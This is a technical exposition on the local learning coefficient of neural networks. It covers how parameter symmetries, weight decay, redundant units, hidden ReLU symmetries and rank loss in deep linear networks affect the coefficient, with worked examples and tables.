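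Freezing U removes every symmetry that would have to change a weight in U. In the 300-weight network, rescaling a unit changes both its incoming and its outgoing weights, so freezing either set prevents it. At the exact fit described above, the refined LLC of the 200 incoming weights is 100 with the outgoing weights frozen, and that of the 100 outgoing weights is 50 with the incoming weights frozen. These add up to 150, but the LLC of the whole network is 140. The surplus of 10 is the offset. Dividing the network's LLC between its layers in this way would attribute 10 units of complexity to directions that don't affect the function.

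Choosing whole units as components avoids the problem here. All 15 weights of one unit include both sides of its rescaling, so the refined LLC of a unit is 7, and the 20 units add up to 140. Similarly, if V contains all four matrices of an attention head, it keeps both the freedom between query and key and the freedom between value and output. For a GPT-2 small head, this gives an offset of 4,096. Freezing the value and output matrices reduces it to 2,048, and letting only the query matrix vary reduces it to zero. Comparing the query matrix of one head with the whole of another would therefore mix two different offsets.

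Wang and colleagues compared the heads of a transformer with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. Over training, the heads' weight-refined LLC curves fell into groups that matched the heads' functions. In the second layer, heads with higher values tended to have memorised more multigrams (common token sequences that may have gaps). Heads of identical shape have the same offset if their matrices have full rank, so always-present symmetry would not explain these differences. Wang and colleagues do not guarantee that the estimated values are accurate in transformers, but they expect the order of two heads to be correct. Offsets can change that order only if they differ between the heads.

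Changing only the data is safer. The always-present symmetries considered here preserve the function on every input, which is how *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) defines a parameter symmetry, so k is the same for every data distribution. Zhao and colleagues use a broader definition that only requires the map to preserve the loss, and such a map may stop being a symmetry when the data change. The remainder of the LLC can still change under either definition. If every input in a new dataset lies well inside the region where one of the 20 ReLU units is off, and the data still cross the creases of the other 19, all 15 of that unit's weights become flat directions. The LLC then falls from 140 to 133, while the offset stays at 10.

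Wang and colleagues used this kind of refinement to separate two induction heads, which continue a sequence of tokens seen earlier in the text. The heads' weight-refined LLCs were nearly identical at the end of training, but when measured on computer code, one was clearly higher. Offsets can't explain this difference, because the heads had the same shapes and the same set of free weights. The comparison has a different weakness, because the definition requires the trained weights to be a local minimum of the loss on code, and a network trained on general text need not be at one.

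### Weight decay in the loss

Weight decay adds a penalty α‖w‖² to the training loss, where α is a small constant. Rescaling a unit changes the sum of its squared weights, so the penalised loss no longer has the rescaling symmetry. In the two-weight example, the penalty is α(a² + u²) = 2αp cosh(2s), which is smallest at s = 0, where the two weights are equal. Near that point, the penalty exceeds its minimum by about 4αps², so the loss now curves upward along the orbit, where it used to be flat. The LLC therefore rises from 1/2 to 1 for every α between 0 and 1.

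The same thing happens in the 300-weight network, where a small enough penalty turns the exact fit with an LLC of 140 into a nearby minimum of the penalised loss with an LLC of 150. The increase stays at 10 as α shrinks, because the LLC describes the limit of small ε. At tolerances well above α, the penalty hardly affects which weights are within tolerance, and the volume still shrinks roughly as ε¹⁴⁰. The exponent of 150 appears only at tolerances well below α.

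Some always-present symmetries survive a penalty on the sum of squared weights. Permutations, sign flips and rotations preserve this sum, so an attention head keeps the symmetries whose matrices A and B are orthogonal. For a GPT-2 small head, these have dimension 2 × 64 × 63/2 = 4,032, about half of the original 8,192, and the offset falls from 4,096 to 2,016. The scaling symmetry of a linear map before a normalisation layer causes a worse problem. Shrinking the map always reduces the penalty without changing the function, so the penalised loss has no local minimum at any non-zero value of the map, and the LLC isn't defined.

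A Gaussian prior over the weights resembles weight decay, but its effect per data point vanishes as the number of data points n grows. The prior contributes a fixed amount to the exponent of the posterior, while the loss term n L_n increases with n. Weight decay with a fixed α, by contrast, keeps its share of the loss however large n becomes. Lau and colleagues note that a prior that is positive at w\* does not affect the leading terms of the volume law.

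Lau and colleagues avoided the change of symmetry in their weight decay experiments by measuring the LLC on the cross-entropy loss alone. They trained ResNet18, an image classifier with ReLU units, on CIFAR10 with penalties between 0 and 0.1, and stronger penalties went with lower LLC estimates. The measured loss had its rescaling symmetry in every run, so a change in the offset does not explain this trend. However, the estimate is supposed to approximate the LLC at a minimum of the measured loss, and with a nonzero penalty the trained weights are not exactly at one. They minimise the sum of the loss and the penalty, so the gradient of the loss alone is −2αw, which is zero only if all weights are zero.

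### Points with smaller orbits

The derivation of the offset assumed that neighbouring orbits all have dimension k. That assumption fails at points that the symmetry moves in fewer directions than it moves their neighbours. A model with two weights that outputs w₁² + w₂² for every input illustrates the problem. Rotating the weight vector leaves the output unchanged, and the orbit of any non-zero vector is a circle, so k = 1 and the ceiling is 1/2.

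If the target is 1, the minima form the unit circle and the LLC is 1/2. If the target is −1, the best available output is 0, at w = 0, which rotations leave fixed. Near that point, the loss exceeds its minimum by about 2(w₁² + w₂²), so the LLC is 1, twice the supposed ceiling, and the remainder ρ is −1/2. Although the two LLCs come from the same architecture, the offset does not cancel, because the orbit has dimension 1 at the minima for the first target and 0 at the minimum for the second.

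Linear networks have such points whenever the weight matrices lose enough rank, and the exact LLC is available there to check the accounting. In ReLU networks, rescaling fails to move a unit only if all its incoming and outgoing weights are zero, which weight decay encourages in units the network doesn't need. The ceiling on the LLC still holds at these points. If a unit in the 300-weight network has all its weights at zero, its incoming weights can take any small non-zero values without changing the function, so the point is a limit of minima where rescaling does move the unit. Any ball around the point contains smaller balls around those minima, so its low-loss volume can't shrink faster than theirs, and its LLC is at most as large as theirs. For the target that needs 19 units, the LLC is therefore at most 135.5.

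## Which symmetries exist only at some parameter values, and how common are they?

The idle unit in the 300-weight network lowered the LLC because its outgoing weights were zero, so its incoming weights could take any value. Other parameter-dependent symmetries also arise when some weights stop affecting the function. In networks with one hidden layer, the two main cases are elimination and overlap. In elimination, a unit's incoming or outgoing weights are zero, so the network could do without the unit. In overlap, two units have the same incoming weights and bias, so a single unit could replace both.

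### The symmetries of one hidden layer

For ReLU networks with one hidden layer and unrestricted inputs, Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, lists every symmetry. Apart from reordering and rescaling units, there are four:

- A unit with zero outgoing weights can have any incoming weights and bias.
- A unit with zero incoming weights outputs the constant ReLU(b), where b is its bias. Its outgoing weights can change freely if the output biases compensate.
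- If one unit's incoming weights and bias are a positive multiple of another's, the two units switch on for the same inputs, and outgoing weight can move from one to the other.
- Some groups of units can reverse direction together, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z.

The first three apply to almost any activation function, except that overlap then requires identical incoming weights and biases.

Reversing a unit means replacing ReLU(z) with ReLU(−z). For a unit with incoming weights w_i, bias b_i and outgoing weight q_i, this subtracts q_i(w_i·x + b_i) from the output. If the sum of q_i w_i over a group of units is zero, a condition known as weight annihilation, reversing the whole group changes the output only by a constant, which the output bias can cancel. For example, ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1) + 2 and ReLU(1 − x) + ReLU(x + 1) are the same function, equal to 2 between −1 and 1 and to 1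 + |x| elsewhere.

Weight annihilation exists only at some parameter values, but it does not create a flat direction. The reversed network lies a finite distance away in weight space, so the symmetry does not change the LLC, and neither do permutations. Ramakrishnan gives an example with two inputs and three units, whose incoming weights are (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) and whose outgoing weights are all 1. The network has 13 weights and biases and three rescalings. When it fits its target exactly, the LLC is 5 at both the original and the reversed weights.

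The example contradicts a lemma in the 2023 paper by Grigsby and colleagues. The lemma gives conditions under which a network's function determines its weights up to reordering and rescaling, and the three-unit network meets them. Ramakrishnan conjectures that the conditions still rule out other symmetries close to the given weights, and only nearby symmetries can affect the LLC.

### One ReLU unit with 15 weights

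Suppose a network fits its target exactly and contains a ReLU unit with 10 incoming weights, 5 outgoing weights and no bias, like the units of the 300-weight network. How much this unit adds to the LLC depends on its state.

- If the unit is active and no other unit has parallel incoming weights, the unit adds 7.
- If its outgoing weights are zero, the unit adds 2.5, which is half of 5.
- If only its incoming weights are zero, the outgoing weights are free, and the loss rises quadratically with the 10 incoming weights. A unit on its own, with a target of zero, then has an LLC of 5.
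- If every input in the data lies well inside the region where the unit is off, the unit adds 0.

In a network with other active units, the third value is slightly lower. Suppose the unit's incoming vector u is small and points in the same direction as another unit's incoming vector. The other unit can then cancel the first one's output by adjusting its own outgoing weights. The loss can therefore be zero along a line of values of u, and there is one such line for each other active unit. If u has length r and makes a small angle θ with one of these lines, the lowest loss achievable by adjusting the other weights is proportional to r²θ². Within the tolerance, u can therefore be up to about √ε from the line in 9 perpendicular directions. The volume of allowed values of u is of order ε^4.5, so the unit adds 4.5 instead of 5. This assumes that the unit's outgoing vector is not parallel to that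 of any other unit.

A unit that overlaps another and has non-zero weights also adds 4.5 to the LLC, under the same assumption. To first order, the function then depends on the two incoming directions (9 numbers each) and the combined outgoing vector (5 numbers). The pair therefore contributes 23/2 = 11.5 to the LLC, compared with 7 for one unit alone.

A single unit that is on for every input in the data computes a linear function, and its only symmetry is rescaling. Several such units together act as a linear layer, and any invertible matrix can mix them without changing the function. If 10 of the 20 units are always on, their 150 weights affect the function only through a matrix with 5 × 10 = 50 entries, so their contribution to the LLC falls from 70 to 25. Linear layers gain further symmetries when their weight matrices lose rank, and exact LLCs are available for such cases in the deep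 linear networks that Hitchcock and Hoogland use as a benchmark.

### Two tanh units

Overlap can also reduce the LLC by making the loss rise more slowly than quadratically. Consider two tanh units with one input, one output and no biases:

f(x) = a₁ tanh(u₁x) + a₂ tanh(u₂x).

The network has four weights and no continuous symmetry that holds at all parameter values. If the target requires two distinct units, the loss curves upward in all four directions, and the LLC is 2.

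Now let the target be a single unit, a tanh(ux), with a and u positive. The network can fit it with a₁ = a, u₁ = u and a₂ = 0. For most values of u₂, changing a₁, u₁ or a₂ alters the function to first order, while changing u₂ has no effect. The loss therefore curves upward in three directions, so the LLC is 3/2.

Alternatively, both units can have incoming weight u and split the outgoing weight a between them, so that a₁ + a₂ = a with both parts non-zero. The minima again form a line, along which outgoing weight moves from one unit to the other. Counting flat directions gives 3/2 again, but this is only an upper bound on the local learning coefficient.

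To find the exact value, set u₁ = u + δ₁ and u₂ = u + δ₂. Let T, T′ and T″ be the function tanh(ux) and its first two derivatives with respect to u. The network's error is then

f − aT = sT + mT′ + qT″ + higher-order terms,

where s = a₁ + a₂ − a, m = a₁δ₁ + a₂δ₂ and q = ½(a₁δ₁² + a₂δ₂²). The three functions are linearly independent, so the loss can be within ε of zero only if s, m and q are all at most of order √ε.

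The coefficients s and m are ordinary coordinates, and each contributes a factor of √ε to the volume. The remaining direction moves the two incoming weights apart while keeping m at zero, so δ₁ = a₂t and δ₂ = −a₁t for some number t. Substituting these into q gives

q = ½a₁a₂(a₁ + a₂)t².

The error is therefore proportional to t² and the loss to t⁴, so t can be as large as about ε^(1/4). The volume is of order √ε × √ε × ε^(1/4) = ε^(5/4), so the LLC is 5/4.

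The two solutions meet where a₂ = 0 and u₂ = u. Near this point, the loss behaves like s² + m² + a₂²(u₂ − u)⁴, up to constant factors. The last term has the same form as w₁²w₂⁴, whose LLC is 1/4 where w₂ = 0 and 1/2 at other points where w₁ = 0. Adding 1 for s and m gives an LLC of 5/4 where the units overlap (u₂ = u) and 3/2 where the second unit is spare, with zero outgoing weight and u₂ ≠ u.

ReLU units give a different exponent. With one input and a bias, each ReLU unit adds a bend to the function. Moving two overlapping bends a small distance t apart, while keeping their average position fixed, changes the function by an amount of order t over an interval whose length is also of order t. The squared error is then of order t³, so this direction contributes 1/3 to the LLC. Hironaka's theorem, which would require even powers, does not apply because the loss of a ReLU network isn't analytic.

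| Solution | Two tanh units, no biases | Two ReLU units with biases |
|---|---|---|
| Two distinct units, both needed | 2 | 2 |
| One needed, the other with zero outgoing weight | 3/2 | 3/2 |
| One needed, both overlapping | 5/4 | 4/3 |

In these pairs, overlap gives a lower LLC than zero outgoing weights. The opposite is true for the unit with 10 incoming and 5 outgoing weights, which adds 4.5 to the LLC when it overlaps another unit and 2.5 when its outgoing weights are zero. The extra degeneracy therefore depends on the layer's shape as well as on whether a unit is redundant.

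### Functional dimension and the LLC

*Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) defines functional dimension using the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs, on a finite set of inputs, with respect to the weights. The functional dimension is the largest rank this matrix has for any finite set of inputs. The rank on a small dataset can be lower. For example, 20 inputs to the 300-weight network produce only 100 output numbers, so the rank on that dataset is at most 100, although the functional dimension can be 280.

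Suppose the network fits its target exactly under squared error, and the data are rich enough to determine the full functional dimension r. The loss at nearby weights is then the average squared change in the function, so the loss Hessian has rank r at smooth points. Since λ is at least half the rank of the Hessian, λ ≥ r/2.

If the functional dimension r is the same at all nearby weights, the LLC equals r/2. The constant rank theorem then gives local coordinates in which the function depends on exactly r of them. The loss lies between two constant multiples of the sum of the squares of those r coordinates, so λ = r/2 with multiplicity 1. A small weight change can raise the functional dimension but cannot lower it, so the functional dimension is constant near any weight where it takes its largest possible value. At such weights, in the ReLU networks covered by the theorem of Grillo and Montúfar,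 the LLC equals the ceiling (d − k)/2.

If the functional dimension is constant near a solution, the LLC equals half of it, but the two can also be equal when it isn't constant. At the tanh solution with a₂ = 0, the functional dimension is 3, while at most nearby weights it is 4. The LLC is still 3/2, because the set of minima has dimension 1, the number of parameters (4) minus the functional dimension (3), so the loss curves upward in every direction perpendicular to it. At the overlapping solution, the functional dimension is 2, but the LLC is 5/4 rather than 1.

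A loss function is Morse–Bott if it curves upward in every direction perpendicular to its set of minima. *Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks* (2023) proves that, for two-layer networks with enough training samples, the loss is Morse–Bott along some branches of the set of perfect solutions but not others. On the Morse–Bott branches, the LLC is half the functional dimension.

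*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) studies a small network that compresses six features into two dimensions and has 12 weights and 6 biases. At one critical point, the features form a hexagon and the LLC is 8.5. This is half of 17, which is the 18 parameters minus one for the rotation symmetry of the two-dimensional space, a symmetry that is always present. At another critical point, the network represents five features as a pentagon, and the sixth feature's two weights and one bias are free. These three extra flat directions reduce the LLC by 3/2, to 7. Moving from the pentagon to the hexagon lowers the loss from 0.069 to 0.048 but raises the LLC.

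Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, proves general results for networks with polynomial activation functions. If the functional dimension is d − k at all the weights that compute the target, the learning coefficient is (d − k)/2, with multiplicity 1. If the functional dimension falls to r at some of these weights, and every always-present symmetry moves them, the LLC there is at most (d − k + r)/4, the midpoint between r/2 and (d − k)/2. The Hessian bound gives a minimum of r/2, so the LLC falls below (d − k)/2 by at least half of the largest possible reduction. The overlapping tanh units fit the same pattern. They have r = 2 and d − k = 4, and their LLC of 5/4 lies between the bounds of 1 and 3/2.

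The set of functions that a network can compute can have singular points, for example where two sheets of the set cross. Graziani's theorem implies that the learning coefficient is lower at these points only if the functional dimension also falls at some weights that compute the function. Weights on different sheets are separated in weight space, and each LLC depends only on the neighbourhood of one weight setting.

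### Exact redundancy is rare in shallow networks

In a network with one hidden tanh layer, elimination and overlap occur only when the weights satisfy exact equations. For example, if each unit has 10 incoming and 5 outgoing weights, a unit's outgoing weights are all zero only if 5 equations hold. The solutions to these equations have a lower dimension than the weight space and therefore zero volume. As *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023) notes, Sussmann's theorem covers almost all weight settings, so reorderings and sign flips are their only symmetries. With probability 1, weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore have no other symmetries.

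The same is true of ReLU networks with one hidden layer, a linear output and unrestricted inputs. Each of the four additional symmetries exists only where the weights satisfy certain equations. Ramakrishnan proves that the weight settings with no symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling are dense, so there is one arbitrarily close to any given weights.

However, networks can come close to these rare points, and a nearby point has nearly the same low-loss region at moderate tolerances. Suppose the spare tanh unit has an outgoing weight of 0.01 instead of zero, and the target includes its contribution. The LLC is then 2 instead of 3/2. But changing the unit's incoming weight affects the loss only in proportion to 0.01², or 0.0001. At tolerances well above this, the incoming weight is effectively free, and the volume shrinks roughly as ε^(3/2). The exponent of 2 appears only at much smaller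 tolerances. The volume these rare points occupy doesn't determine whether training tends to bring networks near them.

### Hidden symmetries of deeper ReLU networks

In deeper ReLU networks, additional symmetries can depend on inequalities instead of equations. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that has one input, two hidden units and a ReLU on its output:

f(x) = ReLU(e·ReLU(ax + b) + f₂·ReLU(cx + d₂) + g).

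Its seven parameters are a, b, c, d₂, e, f₂ and g. When d₂ is negative and the other six are positive, the function has two bends, two non-zero slopes and a constant level on the left. Five numbers describe it, so its functional dimension is 5. The two remaining dimensions come from rescaling the hidden units.

Now suppose c and f₂ are positive and the other five parameters are negative. The first hidden unit is on only for inputs where the output ReLU is off, so a, b and e have no effect. The second unit switches on before the output ReLU does, so its bend doesn't appear in the function. The function is zero up to a point and then rises in a straight line, so two numbers describe it and the functional dimension is 2. The remaining five directions are flat. Two of these come from rescaling, and three are additional.

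Both cases restrict only the signs of the parameters, so each covers an open region of weight space. Small changes to the weights leave the network in the same region, so the functional dimension is constant there. If the network fits its target exactly and the inputs cover the whole line, the LLC is 5/2 in the first region and 1 in the second. Random weights fall into each region with positive probability.

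The ReLU on the output matters in this example because it adds a second layer whose inactive regions can hide what the first layer does. With a linear output and unrestricted inputs, the parameters with additional symmetries have positive volume only in networks with at least two hidden layers. Restricting the inputs to a bounded region can produce the same effect with one hidden layer, because a unit may be off throughout the region and stay off after any small change to its weights.

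In their 2023 paper, Grigsby and colleagues call the additional symmetries hidden symmetries and describe four ways in which they arise.

A unit may never switch on. In later layers, a unit whose incoming weights and bias are all negative is off whatever the network's inputs, because the previous layer's outputs are never negative.

If two units in consecutive layers are never on for the same input, the weight between them has no effect and can vary freely. The first unit sends zero when it is off, and the second outputs zero when it is off. Both units may still be useful to the network.

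A later ReLU may also erase structure that earlier layers created. In the seven-parameter example, the output ReLU is off wherever the first hidden unit is on, so it hides that unit's contribution.

Finally, the activations that reach a unit while it is on may all lie in a flat subset of the layer's activation space, such as a plane in three dimensions. The unit's weights can then move perpendicular to that subset, with a compensating change in the bias, without affecting any value the unit computes.

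The list is partial, and a network can have hidden symmetries without having redundant units. Grillo and Montúfar construct an open set of weight settings that each have a continuous symmetry besides rescaling, even though no smaller network of the same depth can compute the same function. Showing that a ReLU network cannot lose a unit is therefore not enough to show that its LLC has reached the ceiling.

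### How common are hidden symmetries at random weights?

Grigsby and colleagues estimated the functional dimension of randomly initialised networks. Each network had one output, and its input and hidden layers all had the same width of 5, 10 or 15. Depth ranged from 4 to 6, counting the output layer. For each architecture they drew 5,000 sets of weights from a normal distribution with the variance commonly used for ReLU networks, and gave the biases a much smaller variance.

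For each set of weights, they sampled inputs from a standard normal distribution and computed the rank of the gradients of the output with respect to the weights. They used 100 times as many inputs as the largest possible functional dimension. For example, the depth-4 network of width 5 has 95 weights and biases and 15 hidden units, so its functional dimension is at most 80 and its LLC at an exact fit is at most 40. The table gives the share of networks whose rank reached this maximum.

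| Depth | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 6 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Most depth-6 networks therefore had less than the maximum functional dimension, even at width 15. A finite sample of inputs can miss a region where a weight matters, so the computed rank is a lower bound on the functional dimension, and the true share of networks with full functional dimension may be higher than the table shows. Grigsby and colleagues report that changing the number of sampled inputs did not alter their conclusions.

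Part of the improvement with width comes from wider networks being less likely to contain dead units. Each incoming weight and bias is equally likely to be positive or negative. In a network of width 5, a unit in the second or third hidden layer has six of these, and it is dead if all six are negative, which has a 1 in 64 chance. A depth-4 network has ten units in these layers, so about 15% of such networks contain at least one that is dead for this reason alone. At width 10, about 1% do. Grigsby and colleagues also suggest that two units in neighbouring layers are more likely to be active together when the input dimension is larger. In deeper networks, the activations of individual units vary more, which makes it more likely that later layers erase the effect of earlier ones or that units never activate.

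When only the hidden layers were widened and the input dimension stayed at 5, the share of networks with full functional dimension fell slightly. The higher shares at widths 10 and 15 in the table therefore depend on increasing the input dimension at the same time.

Some of the distributions of functional dimension had several peaks, separated by roughly the width of the network. A dead unit should reduce the functional dimension by twice the width, because all its incoming and outgoing weights can vary without changing the function, and a pair of units that are never active together should reduce it by 1. Grigsby and colleagues could not fully explain the peaks, but suggest that the other two mechanisms may be responsible. For a network that fits its target exactly and has constant functional dimension nearby, a gap of one width corresponds to an LLC difference of 2.5 at width 5 and 7.5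 at width 15.

These networks were untrained, so the percentages measure how often hidden symmetries occur at random weights, not how often training produces them. Grigsby and colleagues left the question of how functional dimension changes during training to future work. They conjecture that gradient descent's reported tendency to find flat minima could lead it towards weights with low functional dimension, because a larger set of local symmetries makes the loss flatter.

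## How large are the two effects in a network where both can be computed exactly?

A deep linear network is a neural network without activation functions. It multiplies its input by a series of weight matrices, so it can represent only linear functions, but its loss still has many degenerate minima. Lau and colleagues call it the most realistic setting in which theoretical learning coefficients are available, so they, like Hitchcock and Hoogland, test LLC estimators on it.

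A network that computes W₂W₁x, where both matrices are 3 × 3, is small enough to work through by hand. It has d = 18 parameters, so d/2 = 9. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between the layers leaves the output unchanged. This symmetry has dimension 9, so the offset and the ceiling on the LLC are both 4.5.

Let the target be Bx for some 3 × 3 matrix B, and let the inputs be uncorrelated with unit variance. Up to a constant, the loss is the sum of the squared entries of W₂W₁ − B, so it is minimized exactly when W₂W₁ = B. Only the rank of B affects the possible LLCs, because a change of basis for the inputs and outputs can turn any target of rank r into any other target of rank r, and this multiplies the loss by a factor that stays between two positive constants.

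### Aoyagi's formula

In 2024, Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the lowest LLC over the minimum set, and restated it in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025). *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) notes that in 2005 Aoyagi and Watanabe derived the coefficients for the two-layer case, known in statistics as reduced-rank regression.

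Consider N layers with widths H₀, …, H_N and a target of rank r. The excess widths are e_i = H_i − r. Select the ℓ + 1 smallest of them, with ℓ chosen so that, if S is the sum of the selected ones, every selected excess width is at most S/ℓ and every other one is larger. Let M be S/ℓ rounded up to a whole number, and let a = S − (M − 1)ℓ. Then

λ = ½r(H₀ + H_N − r) + a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ) + S²/(4ℓ) − ¼Σe_i²,

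where the last sum runs over the selected excess widths. The multiplicity at the most degenerate minima is a(ℓ − a) + 1.

For the width-3 network with a target of zero, r = 0 and all three excess widths are 3. Selecting all of them gives ℓ = 2 and S = 9, and the condition holds because 3 is less than 9/2. Rounding 4.5 up gives M = 5, so a = 9 − 8 = 1. The formula gives

λ = 0 + 1/8 + 81/8 − 27/4 = 3.5,

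with multiplicity 1 × 1 + 1 = 2.

Counting dimensions confirms the 3.5. The 3 × 3 matrices of rank r₁ form a set of dimension r₁(6 − r₁). If W₁ has rank r₁, W₂ must send the r₁-dimensional image of W₁ to zero, which leaves W₂ with 3(3 − r₁) free parameters. The pairs (W₁, W₂) with W₂W₁ = 0 and a given r₁ therefore form a set of dimension 9 + 3r₁ − r₁². This is 9 when r₁ is 0 or 3, and 11 when r₁ is 1 or 2. The largest pieces of the minimum set have codimension 18 − 11 = 7, and half of 7 is 3.5.

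The match holds for any number of layers. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, computed the codimension of the minimum set and found that Aoyagi's λ is always half of it. Their version of the multiplicity formula omits the final + 1, so it would give a multiplicity of 0 for a target of rank 3, which is impossible.

The table applies the formula to all four possible ranks. The last two columns split the gap between d/2 = 9 and the lowest LLC into the offset and the remainder.

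| Rank of target | Lowest LLC | Multiplicity there | Highest LLC | Offset | Remainder at the lowest LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 3.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1 |

Even for the zero target, the most degenerate case, the offset accounts for 4.5 of the gap of 5.5. Most of the gap therefore comes from the matrix freedom between the layers. That freedom is the same whatever the network has learned, so this part of the gap is not evidence of structure in the solution.

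Adding biases to both layers changes the offset again. Aoyagi shows that the biases raise λ by half the number of outputs, which is 1.5 in every row here. The six biases raise d/2 by 3. The offset accounts for the other 1.5, because the output bias can cancel any change to the three hidden biases.

### Losing one rank

The first term of the formula, ½r(H₀ + H_N − r), is half the dimension of the set of matrices with rank r. The remaining terms add up to the lowest LLC of a smaller network, with widths H_i − r, whose target is zero. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi prove the corresponding statement for codimensions.

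For a target of rank 1, the first term is 2.5 and the smaller network has width 2. The pairs of 2 × 2 matrices with product zero form three pieces. Two pieces, in which one matrix is zero, have codimension 4. The third, in which both matrices are singular, has codimension 3. The smaller network therefore contributes 1.5, for a total of 4.

For a target of rank 2, the first term is 4 and the smaller network has width 1. Its loss is x²y², where x and y are its two weights. This loss has an LLC of 1/2 with multiplicity 2, so the total is 4.5. A target of rank 3 also gives 4.5. Lowering the rank from 3 to 2 changes the loss from one like (xy − 1)², which has an LLC of 1/2 and multiplicity 1, to x²y². The LLC stays the same, and only the multiplicity can change.

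The multiplicities follow from two rules that Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026) recall in *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*. When a loss is a sum of two parts that depend on different weights, its LLC is the sum of their LLCs, and its multiplicity is the sum of their multiplicities minus 1. When it is a product of two such parts, its LLC is the smaller of the two, and the multiplicities add if the LLCs are equal. At the most degenerate minima for a rank-2 target, the loss behaves like eight squares plus x²y², so the LLC is 8/2 + 1/2 = 4.5 and the multiplicity is 1 + 2 − 1 = 2.

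Even the multiplicity changes only at some of the minima. It is 2 only where both layers have rank 2. If W₁ is invertible and W₂ has rank 2, only W₂ has lost rank, and the multiplicity stays at 1.

Losing one rank also leaves the LLC unchanged at any width and depth if all the layers have equal widths. It replaces a product of N numbers that must equal 1 with a product that must equal 0, and the LLC of that part is 1/2 in both cases. The multiplicity rises from 1 to N at the most degenerate points. With a million data points, log log n is about 2.6, so in a two-layer network the extra multiplicity lowers the free energy by about 2.6, whereas lowering the LLC by 1 would lower it by about 13.8. Someone tracking only the LLC through training could therefore miss a simplification of the function.

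### One function with two LLCs

The table gives a range of LLCs for the rank 1 and rank 0 targets because points in the same minimum set can have different LLCs. The differences are clearest for the zero function.

Near the point W₁ = I, W₂ = 0, W₁ is invertible, so the nine entries of P = W₂W₁ and the nine entries of W₁ form a valid set of coordinates. In these coordinates, the loss is the sum of the squared entries of P and doesn't depend on the other nine, so the LLC is 4.5. The same argument works for any target whenever either layer is invertible, and it gives the column of highest LLCs.

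Now let W₁ be the diagonal matrix with entries 1, 0, 0 and W₂ the diagonal matrix with entries 0, 1, 1. Their product is also zero. Small changes to W₂ can alter any entry in the first column of the product, and small changes to W₁ can alter any entry in its second and third rows. Together these make up seven of the nine entries, so the Hessian has rank 7. The set of minima is smooth here with codimension 7. The lower and upper bounds on the LLC therefore agree, and the LLC is 3.5.

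The network outputs zero for every input at both weight settings, but their LLCs differ by 1, so the LLC depends on the weights as well as the function. With a million data points, this difference lowers the free energy near the second setting by about 13.8, apart from a constant.

No always-present symmetry connects the two settings, because inserting an invertible matrix between the layers doesn't change the rank of either weight matrix. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi use such ranks to classify every point. They also allow changes of basis at the input and output, and show that, together, these changes connect two weight settings exactly when every product of consecutive layers has the same rank in both. For a two-layer network, the relevant ranks are those of W₁, W₂ and W₂W₁. These ranks can take only finitely many combinations of values, so even an infinite minimum set has only finitely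 many kinds of point.

The ranks also determine the LLC. Each piece of the minimum set has typical ranks, and it passes through any point whose ranks don't exceed the corresponding typical ranks. The LLC at a point is half the codimension of the largest piece through it. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi proved this for the lowest LLC and wrote that they expected it to hold at every point. Hitchcock and Hoogland state it as a theorem at every point for networks whose layers all have equal widths. For the zero function in the width-3 network, this formula gives the following values.

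| Ranks of W₁ and W₂ | LLC | Multiplicity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0, or 0 and 3 | 4.5 | 1 |
| 2 and 1, or 1 and 2 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 2 and 0, or 0 and 2 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0 and 0 | 3.5 | 2 |

The row for ranks 1 and 1 can be checked directly. Suppose the first hidden unit only receives input, the third only sends output, and the second does neither. The Hessian then has rank 5, which contributes 2.5 to the LLC. The rest of the loss is |x|²|y|², where x holds two of the second unit's incoming weights and y two of its outgoing weights. Each factor has an LLC of 1, so their product has an LLC of 1 with multiplicity 2, and the total is 3.5.

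### Orbits at low-rank points

In a linear network, orbits are smaller than usual wherever both layers have lost rank. In the diagonal example with ranks 1 and 2, the orbit has dimension 9 − 2 × 1 = 7. The minimum set there has dimension 11, so four of its flat directions don't come from the always-present symmetry. Where all the weights are zero, the orbit is a single point, because a change of basis leaves a zero matrix unchanged.

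Calculating the ceiling from these smaller orbits would give (18 − 7)/2 = 5.5 at the diagonal example and 9 at zero. Both are valid upper bounds here, but neither is useful, since no minimum of this network has an LLC above 4.5. The orbit dimension at typical weights, 9, gives the right ceiling everywhere. Because the offset is fixed at 4.5, the difference between any two LLCs of this network equals the difference between their remainders, even at points where the symmetry acts on fewer directions. This is not true of some other models, such as the rotation-invariant model with two weights.

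### Depth and shape

Adding layers makes the offset even larger relative to the remainder. Each extra layer of width 3 adds 9 weights and 9 more dimensions of matrix freedom, so the ceiling stays at 4.5 at any depth. For the zero target, the lowest LLC is 3.5 with two layers and 3 with three or more. At ten layers, d/2 is 45, the offset is 40.5 and the remainder is at most 1.5. If all widths are H and there are more than H layers, Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi's formula gives a lowest LLC of H(H + 1)/4, while the ceiling is H²/2. The remainder is therefore less than half the ceiling, and the offset grows with every layer.

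A narrow hidden layer, which is common in practice, has the opposite effect. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a standard method of fine-tuning large networks, freezes a trained weight matrix and learns an update BA, with a small hidden width between A and B. Ferry and colleagues approximate the network as linear in this update and show that its LLC matches that of a two-layer linear network, provided the relevant low-rank updates can be distinguished using the data.

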